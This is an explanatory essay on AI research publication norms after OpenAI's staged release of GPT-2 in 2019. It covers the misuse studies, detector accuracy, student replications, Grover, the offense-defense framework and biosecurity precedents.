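# Responsible publication norms for AI research after GPT-2

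## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, February to November 2019

Publication norms in AI research are researchers' shared expectations about what to disclose, to whom and when. They cover papers, code, data and trained models. Machine learning researchers had long published nearly everything. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, drew wide attention by breaking with this custom. It announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it.

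A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It generates text by repeating this prediction, adding each new word to the text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. These numbers are also called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. A competent team can use a paper about a model to build something similar if it has the data, computers and time. Anyone who has the weights can run the model immediately and can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on texts they choose.

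Researchers commonly shared both their code and their trained models. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that much new work appeared online with anything from a rough outline of the method to the source code, which let researchers build on one another's results. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the decision to withhold the full model was unusual for a community so open about sharing trained models.

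The argument for making exceptions starts from dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but whose results could also be used to cause harm. Work on dangerous viruses is the standard example. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) supplied a more general term, "information hazard", for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a bare idea, because showing that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. Drawing attention to information already in print can also make it more dangerous. In the case of GPT-2, the weights resemble hazardous data, the technical paper spreads the idea, and press coverage draws attention to it. Bostrom added that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an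 adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. The typology gives no rule for deciding what to publish, and Bostrom expressly left aside how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

### Proposals before GPT-2

Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors had addressed the practical question a year before GPT-2, in a report that grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. The co-authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. Brundage later joined them there, and all three put their names to the GPT-2 announcement.

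Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of AI seriously, let it influence their priorities and norms, and contact the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should look for good practices in disciplines with more experience of dual-use problems, especially computer security, and adopt them where they fit. The discussion should include more kinds of people, from civil society to national security experts.

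Computer security already had a practice called responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw and give the maker a chance to fix it before telling the public. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers might likewise delay some findings or leave them unpublished. They pointed out that openness comes in degrees, from a vague description to pseudocode, working source code, or the trained model with tutorials. The less a group shares, the more skill and computing power an imitator needs, which slows down criminals and legitimate researchers alike.

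They then sketched alternatives to full openness, as subjects for study and not as settled policy:

- Researchers in areas of special concern could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, as some already did in biotechnology and computer security.
- A central provider could let customers use a capability without handing over the underlying system. The provider could cap the rate of use and forbid abuse in its terms. Against this, a determined user might reconstruct the system from its answers, and the provider itself would gain power.
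- Developers could share sensitive results only with organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics.

Two cautions in the same report apply to what OpenAI did next. Brundage and colleagues wrote that concerns about misuse should not be an excuse for secrecy whose real motive is commercial, and that anyone who adopts a more closed practice should state the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. They also doubted that restrictions on code could fully succeed, since some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could use espionage, but they were more hopeful about reducing the risk from less capable attackers.

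### The announcement of 14 February 2019

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was trained only to predict the next word, but this gave it some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions, though well below the level of specialised systems. It was strikingly good at continuing text that a user had started. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recalled a sample that continued two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes. OpenAI estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and described impossible events, such as fires burning under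 water.

OpenAI released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data, and the training code. It named four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. People already did all of these by hand, but the worry was that a machine able to write passable text in any quantity would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run.

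OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, a statement of principles from the previous year, that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. In the post, it suggested that GPT-2 might be the start of this. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as disciplines with long-running debates about responsible publication, and hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study for AI. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

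OpenAI also conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. (By 2024, training a model of this class cost about $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*.) OpenAI claimed only that withholding the model would limit the number of organisations able to release one like it at first, and would give the field more time to talk. Evidence that others could copy GPT-2 therefore does not by itself refute the strategy. Its success depends on whether the delay was long enough and whether anybody used it well.

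OpenAI described the release as an experiment in responsible disclosure, but the analogy with computer security was loose. A single company can often fix a software flaw once a security researcher reports it, but no company could fix the public's readiness to believe a plausible news story.

### Clark's case for a precedent

Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued the company's case in the press. He said that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, and gave it "one or two years" (Datanami, 2019). He also argued that nobody could list in advance everything a general language model might do, so someone had to test it to find out. He told reporters that many people outside OpenAI were better than its own staff at thinking up malicious uses (BetaNews, *Fake news*).

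In August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). AI had hardly any, so OpenAI was creating its own. This argument gave the episode its lasting interest, and it does not require GPT-2 to have been very dangerous, because practice makes most sense while mistakes do little harm. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent for others.

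Clark spoke candidly about the publicity in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview from the day of the announcement. He compared OpenAI to a lawn mower maker that opens its press campaign by admitting that the mower sometimes leaks oil. He reasoned that journalists felt the harmful side of AI got too little coverage, so giving them the subject might produce a better discussion. In the same interview, Brundage said that laboratories had withheld results before, but that OpenAI was new in openly giving misuse as its reason, in the hope of establishing a norm. This at least met the 2018 report's standard of stating reasons, though a stated reason can still be incomplete. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records that policy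 circles mostly welcomed the move, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for attention.

### Four stages and four partners

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release", which it defined as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study their properties and effects. The stages were as follows.

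| 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (announced as 117 million) | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million (announced as 345 million) | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million (earlier given as 762 million) | First version of a report on social impacts, template for a sharing agreement |
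| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

OpenAI corrected its parameter counts during the staged release, which has confused readers. The models labeled "117M" and "345M" in the early posts are the same ones labeled 124M and 355M in later documents.

In May OpenAI judged that the 355M model was much less risky than the full one and that many groups could already train something comparable. OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that some other laboratories, including the makers of Grover, a news-writing model, had been similarly cautious. It planned to publish the largest model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version led it to reconsider. Neither did, and although other organisations had released larger language models by November, OpenAI said it had kept to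 its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

While releasing GPT-2 publicly in stages, OpenAI shared the larger models privately with four research institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written text. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use the models. The University of Oregon examined biases in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

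*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the episode, includes the terms of the agreement that partners signed. A partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. It had to report its progress every four weeks, send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and get written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. These terms gave OpenAI a say over research into its own product, which matters when interpreting the results, although the Middlebury findings, at least, were not favorable to the model.

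### The evidence on misuse

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential wrongdoers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with few skills and resources, driven by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consisted of people who could program well enough to build a malicious tool, such as a spam generator. The highest tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state.

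To watch the lower two tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had faded by the May release. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to February's press coverage. If they were right, the announcement itself created a small attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though it seems to have led to no harm.

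The Cornell work tested whether larger models were more convincing. In an early experiment, people picked the best of the machine's articles to show to readers. In one group, 72% judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch then removed the human selection. For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a simple program removed stray advertisements and similar text. Two hundred people per model, recruited on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

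The 355M model scored 6.07 on average, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. Only the gap between the 355M and 774M models was statistically significant, though the 1.5B model produced more of the best stories. Readers often noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none of them wrote that a machine might be the author.

OpenAI cited the small difference between the 774M model and the full model as a reason to release the latter. That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since the 774M model was already public and the full model added little. But the measurable difference was between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had released the 774M model in August, before Kreps and McCain ran this version of the study. Comparing each model only with the previous release can also miss the total effect of several releases. The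 results come from a single topic, with an opening sentence written by a professional journalist.

Middlebury's researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, tested what a motivated group could do by fine-tuning GPT-2. They assembled four collections of extremist writing: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist texts, and Marxist-Leninist works. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each collection and had each copy continue the same opening phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. Since there is no good measure of ideology in text, they counted distinctive words and checked whether software could sort the outputs by topic. The outputs fell into clear ideological groups and used the vocabulary of their sources. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced a tirade against Christianity before returning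 to its usual theme, apparently because one of the manifestos quoted such views to rebut them.

The study showed that a small collection of texts was enough to make GPT-2 produce consistent propaganda. It did not measure whether the propaganda would persuade anyone, or whether extremist groups, which already had plenty of writers, needed it. The Middlebury team planned to test the model's output on readers.

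### Why 95% accuracy was too low

Releasing the model would carry less risk if platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text. For the November release, OpenAI built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised output from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues measured this on long passages, half human and half synthetic, and accuracy was lower on short ones. Determined users could also reduce accuracy by fine-tuning the model that writes the text. In an earlier test with GPT-2 itself as the detector, accuracy dropped from between 83% and 85% to 76% after the model writing the text was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

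Most posts on a real platform come from people, so even a detector with 95% accuracy can flag more human posts than synthetic ones. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, ten of them synthetic. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch nine or ten of the synthetic posts, but it will also flag 5% of the 990 human posts, which is about 50. A moderator who deletes all of the roughly 60 flagged posts will be wrong about five times out of six.

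This is why OpenAI wrote that the detector was not accurate enough to work alone and needed to be combined with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as how fast an account posts or how many accounts share an internet address. In August, OpenAI had said that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the same forum would see about one false flag for every ten correct ones.

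Middlebury found a use for a much weaker detector, the one built into Grover, which missed most of the fine-tuned extremist texts but almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated. With so few false alarms, even one or two flags among a hundred posts from the same network give an investigator good reason to look closer. OpenAI published its own detector so that others could improve it, and acknowledged that this would also help people who wanted to evade it.

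### Recommendations and blind spots

Solaiman and colleagues closed with three recommendations for the field. First, they called for frameworks to weigh the benefits and harms of a release before publication, which they had found difficult and had no settled method for doing. Second, they asked for infrastructure that would let outsiders help analyze risks. OpenAI had negotiated each partnership separately, which would not work for dozens of models, so they suggested vetting researchers once for access to several. They also warned that every extra partner raises the chance of a leak, and that private sharing can exclude researchers who cannot afford to train such models themselves. Third, they wanted laboratories to talk to one another before publishing. OpenAI had not known in February how soon others would build similar systems, and it learned little about how far replication attempts had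 progressed.

When OpenAI made its November decision, it had the least evidence about the actors who could do the most harm. Monitoring forums can detect amateurs who boast or ask for help, but not an intelligence service, a careful criminal group, or synthetic text that nobody has recognised as synthetic. OpenAI also could not tell from nine quiet months whether the delay had prevented misuse or there had been little to prevent, because it had no comparison case in which it published everything in February. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the limits of monitoring. They expected staged release to affect mainly the low and middle tiers of actors, and regarded governments and specialist companies as better placed to track the top tier. They also mentioned that several governments, which they did not name, had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

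## Objections, replications and the question of who gains from publication, 2019 to 2020

Many machine-learning researchers objected within days to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Some thought the model was unremarkable and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. Others accepted that machine-written text could do harm, but argued that publishing the full model would protect people better.

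### The case for releasing the model

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in the online magazine The Gradient, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the magazine, set out a general theory of when secrecy helps. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about a destructive technology protects nobody, so society has to restrict the materials and the know-how. Deceptive technologies work on people's beliefs, and Zhang argued that they "lose most of their powers if the public is broadly aware" of the possible manipulation.

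Zhang's example was photo editing. Stalin had rivals erased from historical photographs after executing them, when few people knew this could be done. Photoshop later let high school students do the same, yet society came through "relatively unscathed", which Zhang attributed to everyone knowing about Photoshop. He expected readers to become as sceptical of machine-written text as they were of photographs.

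This argument supports publicity, which GPT-2 already had. Zhang gave other reasons for releasing the weights. He argued that researchers work faster when they can build on one another's models, and that outsiders can check a laboratory's claims. Artists and hobbyists who use open models also reach people who would never read a research blog. He feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He accepted a short delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, as long as the developer committed to a release date.

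The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI had handled the release, whether or not withholding the model was correct. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but had given academics only the small one, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. OpenAI had also published a short list of possible misuses instead of a risk assessment, and outsiders could not test the list without the model. The EFF also worried about the precedent, because private laboratories already had commercial reasons to withhold code and data, and the custom of open publication was a social pressure against doing so.

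Finally, the EFF objected that OpenAI had misused the phrase "responsible disclosure", because there was no vendor to warn about GPT-2 and OpenAI had set no date for full release. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, and to consult outside experts before making such decisions. OpenAI partly met these requests in May by announcing research partnerships and a staged release, but it still set no date for releasing the largest model.

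Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating it.

### The charge of hype, and two replies

The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, in a post reproduced by Zeus News, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" and wrote that the world had "promptly lost its mind" over a language model. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, an ordinary practice that produced a burst of alarming stories on the same day. It suggested that an accurate headline would have said OpenAI had improved a text generator.

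Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a published model, with no great algorithmic advance. But he thought the critics had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hard part of a technology. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) and cited GPT-2's result on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of next words a model treats as equally likely, so lower is better. The previous best score on LAMBADA was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and people score between 1 and 2.

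Zelikman also answered the Photoshop comparison, arguing that people mostly use pictures to support claims but make the claims in words, so they cannot discount text as easily as photographs. He was less worried about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments in favour of repealing American net neutrality rules had been easy to spot because they followed nearly identical templates, but a language model could write thousands of different short comments. Websites could respond by verifying every user's identity, and users by trusting only people they knew, but the internet would lose something valuable either way.

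He conceded that someone would probably publish an equivalent model within a few months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own anyway. He still argued that withholding the model gave lawmakers some time and let the field debate release while the stakes were low.

### Two student replications

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that it would take at least a couple of months to successfully copy the withheld model. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed eighty processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent. Trial and error might double that cost.

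In August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replication. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had donated. Neither student had worked on language modeling before. They adapted the code of another model, Grover, changing its training objective to match GPT-2's and keeping most of its settings. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they built a similar dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and removed duplicates and very short documents. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

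Gokaslan and colleagues said they published because many other people could do the same work and because large language models were the best available tools for recognising text generated by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's restraint slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 for about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. He at first intended to publish it. With OpenAI's help, he then found that it was much worse than GPT-2, as he reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*.

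| Test (perplexity, lower is better) | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had made mistakes in his first evaluation, including mixing training data with test data. He now doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. After discussing the question with other researchers, he still decided against release. He believed he had found the faults in his training setup and that they were easy to fix, so someone might use his weights as a shortcut to a stronger model.

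The two attempts suggest that withholding kept a full-strength model of this size off the public internet for about six months. OpenAI had reported in August that nobody had released one, although several groups had replicated GPT-2 and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Well-equipped organisations were therefore delayed less than the public. After the Brown release, OpenAI's remaining months of delay could have prevented very little.

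Leahy's result shows that money and a published paper were not quite enough to copy GPT-2, because small choices in training made a large difference. The Brown students avoided much of that trouble by reusing another team's working code. Their success is good evidence of how easily people could copy GPT-2 in a field that published nearly everything else, but weaker evidence of how long a copy would have taken if other groups had also kept their training code private.

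### Grover and the defensive use of generators

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence described Grover, a model they built to write fake news so that they could learn how to detect it. Computer security researchers call this threat modeling, which means working out what an attacker could do and how to stop it. A user can specify a headline, a publication, a date and the authors, and Grover writes an article to fit. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2. It cost about $25,000 to train, plus $10,000 to gather the news articles it learned from. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters scored the rewrites 2.42 for trustworthiness on a three-point scale, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

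Zellers and colleagues then adapted several language models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, training each on 5,000 examples of both kinds. Against text from the largest Grover, a detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for detectors built from other models. The team concluded that a generator is the best defense against its own output, and that keeping such models private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks".

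The Grover detector that scored 92% was about four times as large as its biggest rival. A Grover detector of the rival's size scored about 80%, so more than half of the gap came from size. The detector and the generator were also two snapshots from the same training run, so the defender had something very close to the attacker's own model. In a harder test, the defender had only 16 to 256 articles from the attacker's model, and accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. This is arguably better evidence for openness than the 92% figure, because it suggests that even a weaker public generator helps defenders who have seen little of an attacker's output.

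Rowan Zellers explained Grover's release policy in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). The team published its code and the smaller models at once, and sent the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Zellers thought Grover was too weak and too hard to control to do serious damage, and expected a determined adversary to train a bigger model. He was unhappy with how he vetted applicants, which took a lot of time and followed rules his team had made up alone. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage publishing an attack before there was a defense.

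OpenAI's detection research partly supported the opposite conclusion. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, the basis of OpenAI's November detector, recognised GPT-2's output more accurately than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity did. They suggested this was because a model made only for analysis can process a passage in both directions, while a generator works from left to right. The two teams used different models and different kinds of text, so neither result refutes the other. But if RoBERTa works well, a defender mainly needs samples of machine-written text to train it on. OpenAI had published such samples in May, while it was still withholding the two biggest models.

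Published samples are also of limited use for training detectors. A generator can pick its next word in several ways, and some detectors trained on text generated one way fell to about 50% accuracy on text generated another way. Someone with the model's weights can produce training text in all these ways and fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Releasing a generator therefore helps defenders, though less than Zellers and colleagues claimed. Solaiman and colleagues replied that it also enables misuse.

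### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to weigh these effects. Both worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. They asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent misuse. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh a loss of security. Their framework comes down to four main questions:

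1. Would attackers or defenders get the knowledge even if nobody published it? Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The likelier it is for one side, the less publication changes for that side.
2. Can each side understand the knowledge and apply it? A paper may contain everything a reader needs, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and further skill.
3. Does a good defense exist, and would publication bring more people to work on it?
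4. How hard is it to spread the defense? A company can change its own website in one step, but replacing every lock in a city takes the cooperation of thousands of owners.

The first two questions together imply that attackers of middling capability gain most from publication. The most capable would have found the knowledge themselves, and the least capable cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall within it depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had just missed it, code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training.

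Publishing a software flaw after a short warning to the vendor tends to favour defenders. Attackers may find the flaw anyway, since flaws are plentiful and easier to discover than scientific results. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

The case for publishing is much weaker for research on making a dangerous virus. Fewer attackers could make the discovery on their own, so publication helps them more. Openness would protect people mainly by helping researchers develop a vaccine, but some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at one. Where a treatment is within reach, the case for publishing may be stronger.

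GPT-2 falls somewhere between these cases. OpenAI published the idea but withheld the weights, which mattered most to people who could run and adapt a model but not train one, such as a small spam business. A government could train its own, though Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its most capable misusers. Among defenders, they expected large platforms such as Facebook to have the staff to reach the same insights unaided. The defenders who stood to gain from the weights were mostly academics and small groups, for whom Anandkumar and the EFF had spoken.

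Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that detection, the obvious defense against machine-written articles, would work. An attacker with a copy of the detector can generate many articles and keep only those that pass. Grover's developers tried this and found the remaining articles harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The human habits that machine-written text exploits also can't be patched the way software can. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does.

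Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is better for judging the direction of an effect than its size. For GPT-2 the size was probably small, since even people with the weights struggled to produce convincing messages in bulk without close human supervision, according to Solaiman and colleagues. Shevlane and Dafoe would answer that researchers should judge a whole line of work rather than one model's weaknesses. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer for propaganda, but before the end of 2019 Grover and Salesforce's CTRL model let users steer the output with details such as a title.

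### If there is no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe agree with the EFF that the comparison with computer security fails because nobody can patch society the way they patch software, but they draw the opposite conclusion. The EFF argues that the public has to know because it is the public that has to adapt, and that waiting only lets powerful institutions catch up. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure is safe in computer security because a repair follows, and that without a repair, publication still helps attackers but does less for everyone else.

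Other researchers used the analogy with information security against OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, had first called such models harmless. When his team published CTRL, he acknowledged the danger but argued that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against it, as in information security. Both arguments relied on the norms of a field where flaws can usually be fixed quickly.

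Zhang thought public awareness counted as a fix, but Shevlane and Dafoe objected that constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information as well. Solaiman and colleagues describe two relevant experiments. In one, crowd workers did no better than chance at guessing whether a person or a machine had written a passage, even though they knew from the question that some of the text was synthetic. Students who had first worked through examples did much better. In the other, a program that highlights statistically unusual words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Awareness alone may make readers warier, but they need practice or tools to tell which text to suspect.

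That supports the EFF on one point, since someone has to develop the tools and the training, but it does not mean that everyone needs the weights. The public could learn what was possible from OpenAI's paper and samples, and giving more academics access would have met much of the research need. This only partly answers Howard, who worried that a technology stays mysterious to people who cannot use it themselves and thought that a broad community would build better defenses than a few approved teams. He weighed these concerns against the danger of surprising an unprepared public with a new capability, and concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

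### If someone else will publish anyway

In May 2019 OpenAI listed the likelihood and timing of replication by others among the factors in its decision to release the 355M model. By November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the results from what OpenAI had already published. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to set aside the likelihood of replication by others and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than consider the effect of a single decision.

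In 2019 Gokaslan and Cohen published their replication of GPT-2 partly because other people could replicate it too. In September the Washington team dropped its vetting and let anyone download the largest Grover, partly because other large models were already public. Each group could truthfully say that its release changed little. But each release also made that argument easier for the next group, and Gokaslan and Cohen had relied directly on Grover's code. If everyone reasons this way, the prediction that somebody will publish comes true whether or not publication is wise.

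The field-wide rule also has a weakness, because no laboratory can impose it. Leahy held back, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, kept some of its own unreleased, but one willing team was enough to put a full-size model online. Once equivalent weights are public, keeping another copy private protects nobody, whatever rule the field should have followed. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is therefore most useful before the first release, while a shared decision to wait can still make a difference. OpenAI faced that choice in February, but when it was deciding whether to publish its model in November, a close equivalent had been public since August.

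## Biosecurity precedents, NeurIPS impact statements and the six recommendations, 2019 to 2021

In 2019, AI had nobody to make a shared decision to delay publication and no way to hold researchers to one. Biology had an advisory board for dual-use research, risk levels for microbes and inspectors for laboratories, so people drafting publication norms for AI studied what biologists did and how well it had worked.

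### Bird flu and biosafety levels

The best-known case concerned H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam mutated H5N1 and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it became airborne. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 gene into the flu virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. The results could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, but they could also help someone make a similar virus.

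In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* omit from two papers the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board reversed its advice, and the journals published both papers that year without redactions.

The board could only advise, and because it reversed its position, nobody found out whether the journals would have complied. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, mentions this limitation but still encourages the AI field to explore a similar body. The US government had created the biosecurity board after the terrorist and anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership preferred not to wait for an equivalent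 disaster in AI.

Biosafety levels are a more routine tool. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe them in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a paper on machine-made images, audio, video and text. Organisations such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sort microorganisms by risk and set precautions for each level. At level 1, researchers work at an open bench. At level 4, which covers Ebola, they need special clothing, an airlock and special waste disposal. A safety officer inside the laboratory enforces the rules, and outside auditors make unannounced checks.

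The Partnership on AI suggested that AI research could have similar levels, with a different publication strategy for each. Its white paper offered some criteria for a higher level, such as making an activity vastly easier to scale, or enabling machines to impersonate "humans or human capabilities". The second criterion would cover most work on language models, so the levels would need much finer definitions.

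The analogy holds in that both fields produce dual-use research and can match precautions to risk, but it is much weaker on enforcement. Work on a dangerous virus needs a specialised laboratory, which inspectors can visit and funders can stop paying for. In the United States, federally funded research on people also needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects participants. The Partnership noted that such boards would miss much AI research, because companies fund a lot of it and the rules exempt some uses of second-hand data. The boards also generally consider harm to participants, not to society. AI researchers can also post a model online without going through a journal, as the Brown students did with their copy of GPT-2.

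Biosafety levels also govern how people handle a microbe, not what they publish about it. Biologists had not settled what to publish either. In 2018 a journal published a method for synthesising horsepox, although microbiologists warned that it could help someone bring back smallpox.

### Options between full release and secrecy

A few months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote that the debate focused too much on "release" or "don't release". They divided the decision into three choices, which a researcher can combine in many ways.

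| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| What to release | A working system, source code, training data, a trained model, or a paper with more or less detail |
| When | At once, on a date announced in advance, in stages, after an outside event such as a replication, or after periodic reassessment |
| To whom | Everyone, applicants approved one by one, people vetted once for a whole level of risk, or an informal circle of trusted groups |

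Developers can also build precautions into the product. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, required users to speak particular phrases instead of accepting any recording, which made it harder to clone someone's voice without consent.

The best option depends on how close a technique is to causing harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone illustrated the steps towards harm with voice cloning. A fraudster has to know about the technique and believe it will help, then find the skills and tools to use it, and will only keep using it if it pays. Synthetic photographs of faces had been quite realistic for more than a year before websites let anyone make one instantly. People running fake accounts could then use synthetic faces instead of stolen photographs, which a reverse image search can expose. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this progression an "access ratchet", because people who gain easy access to a technology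 rarely lose it.

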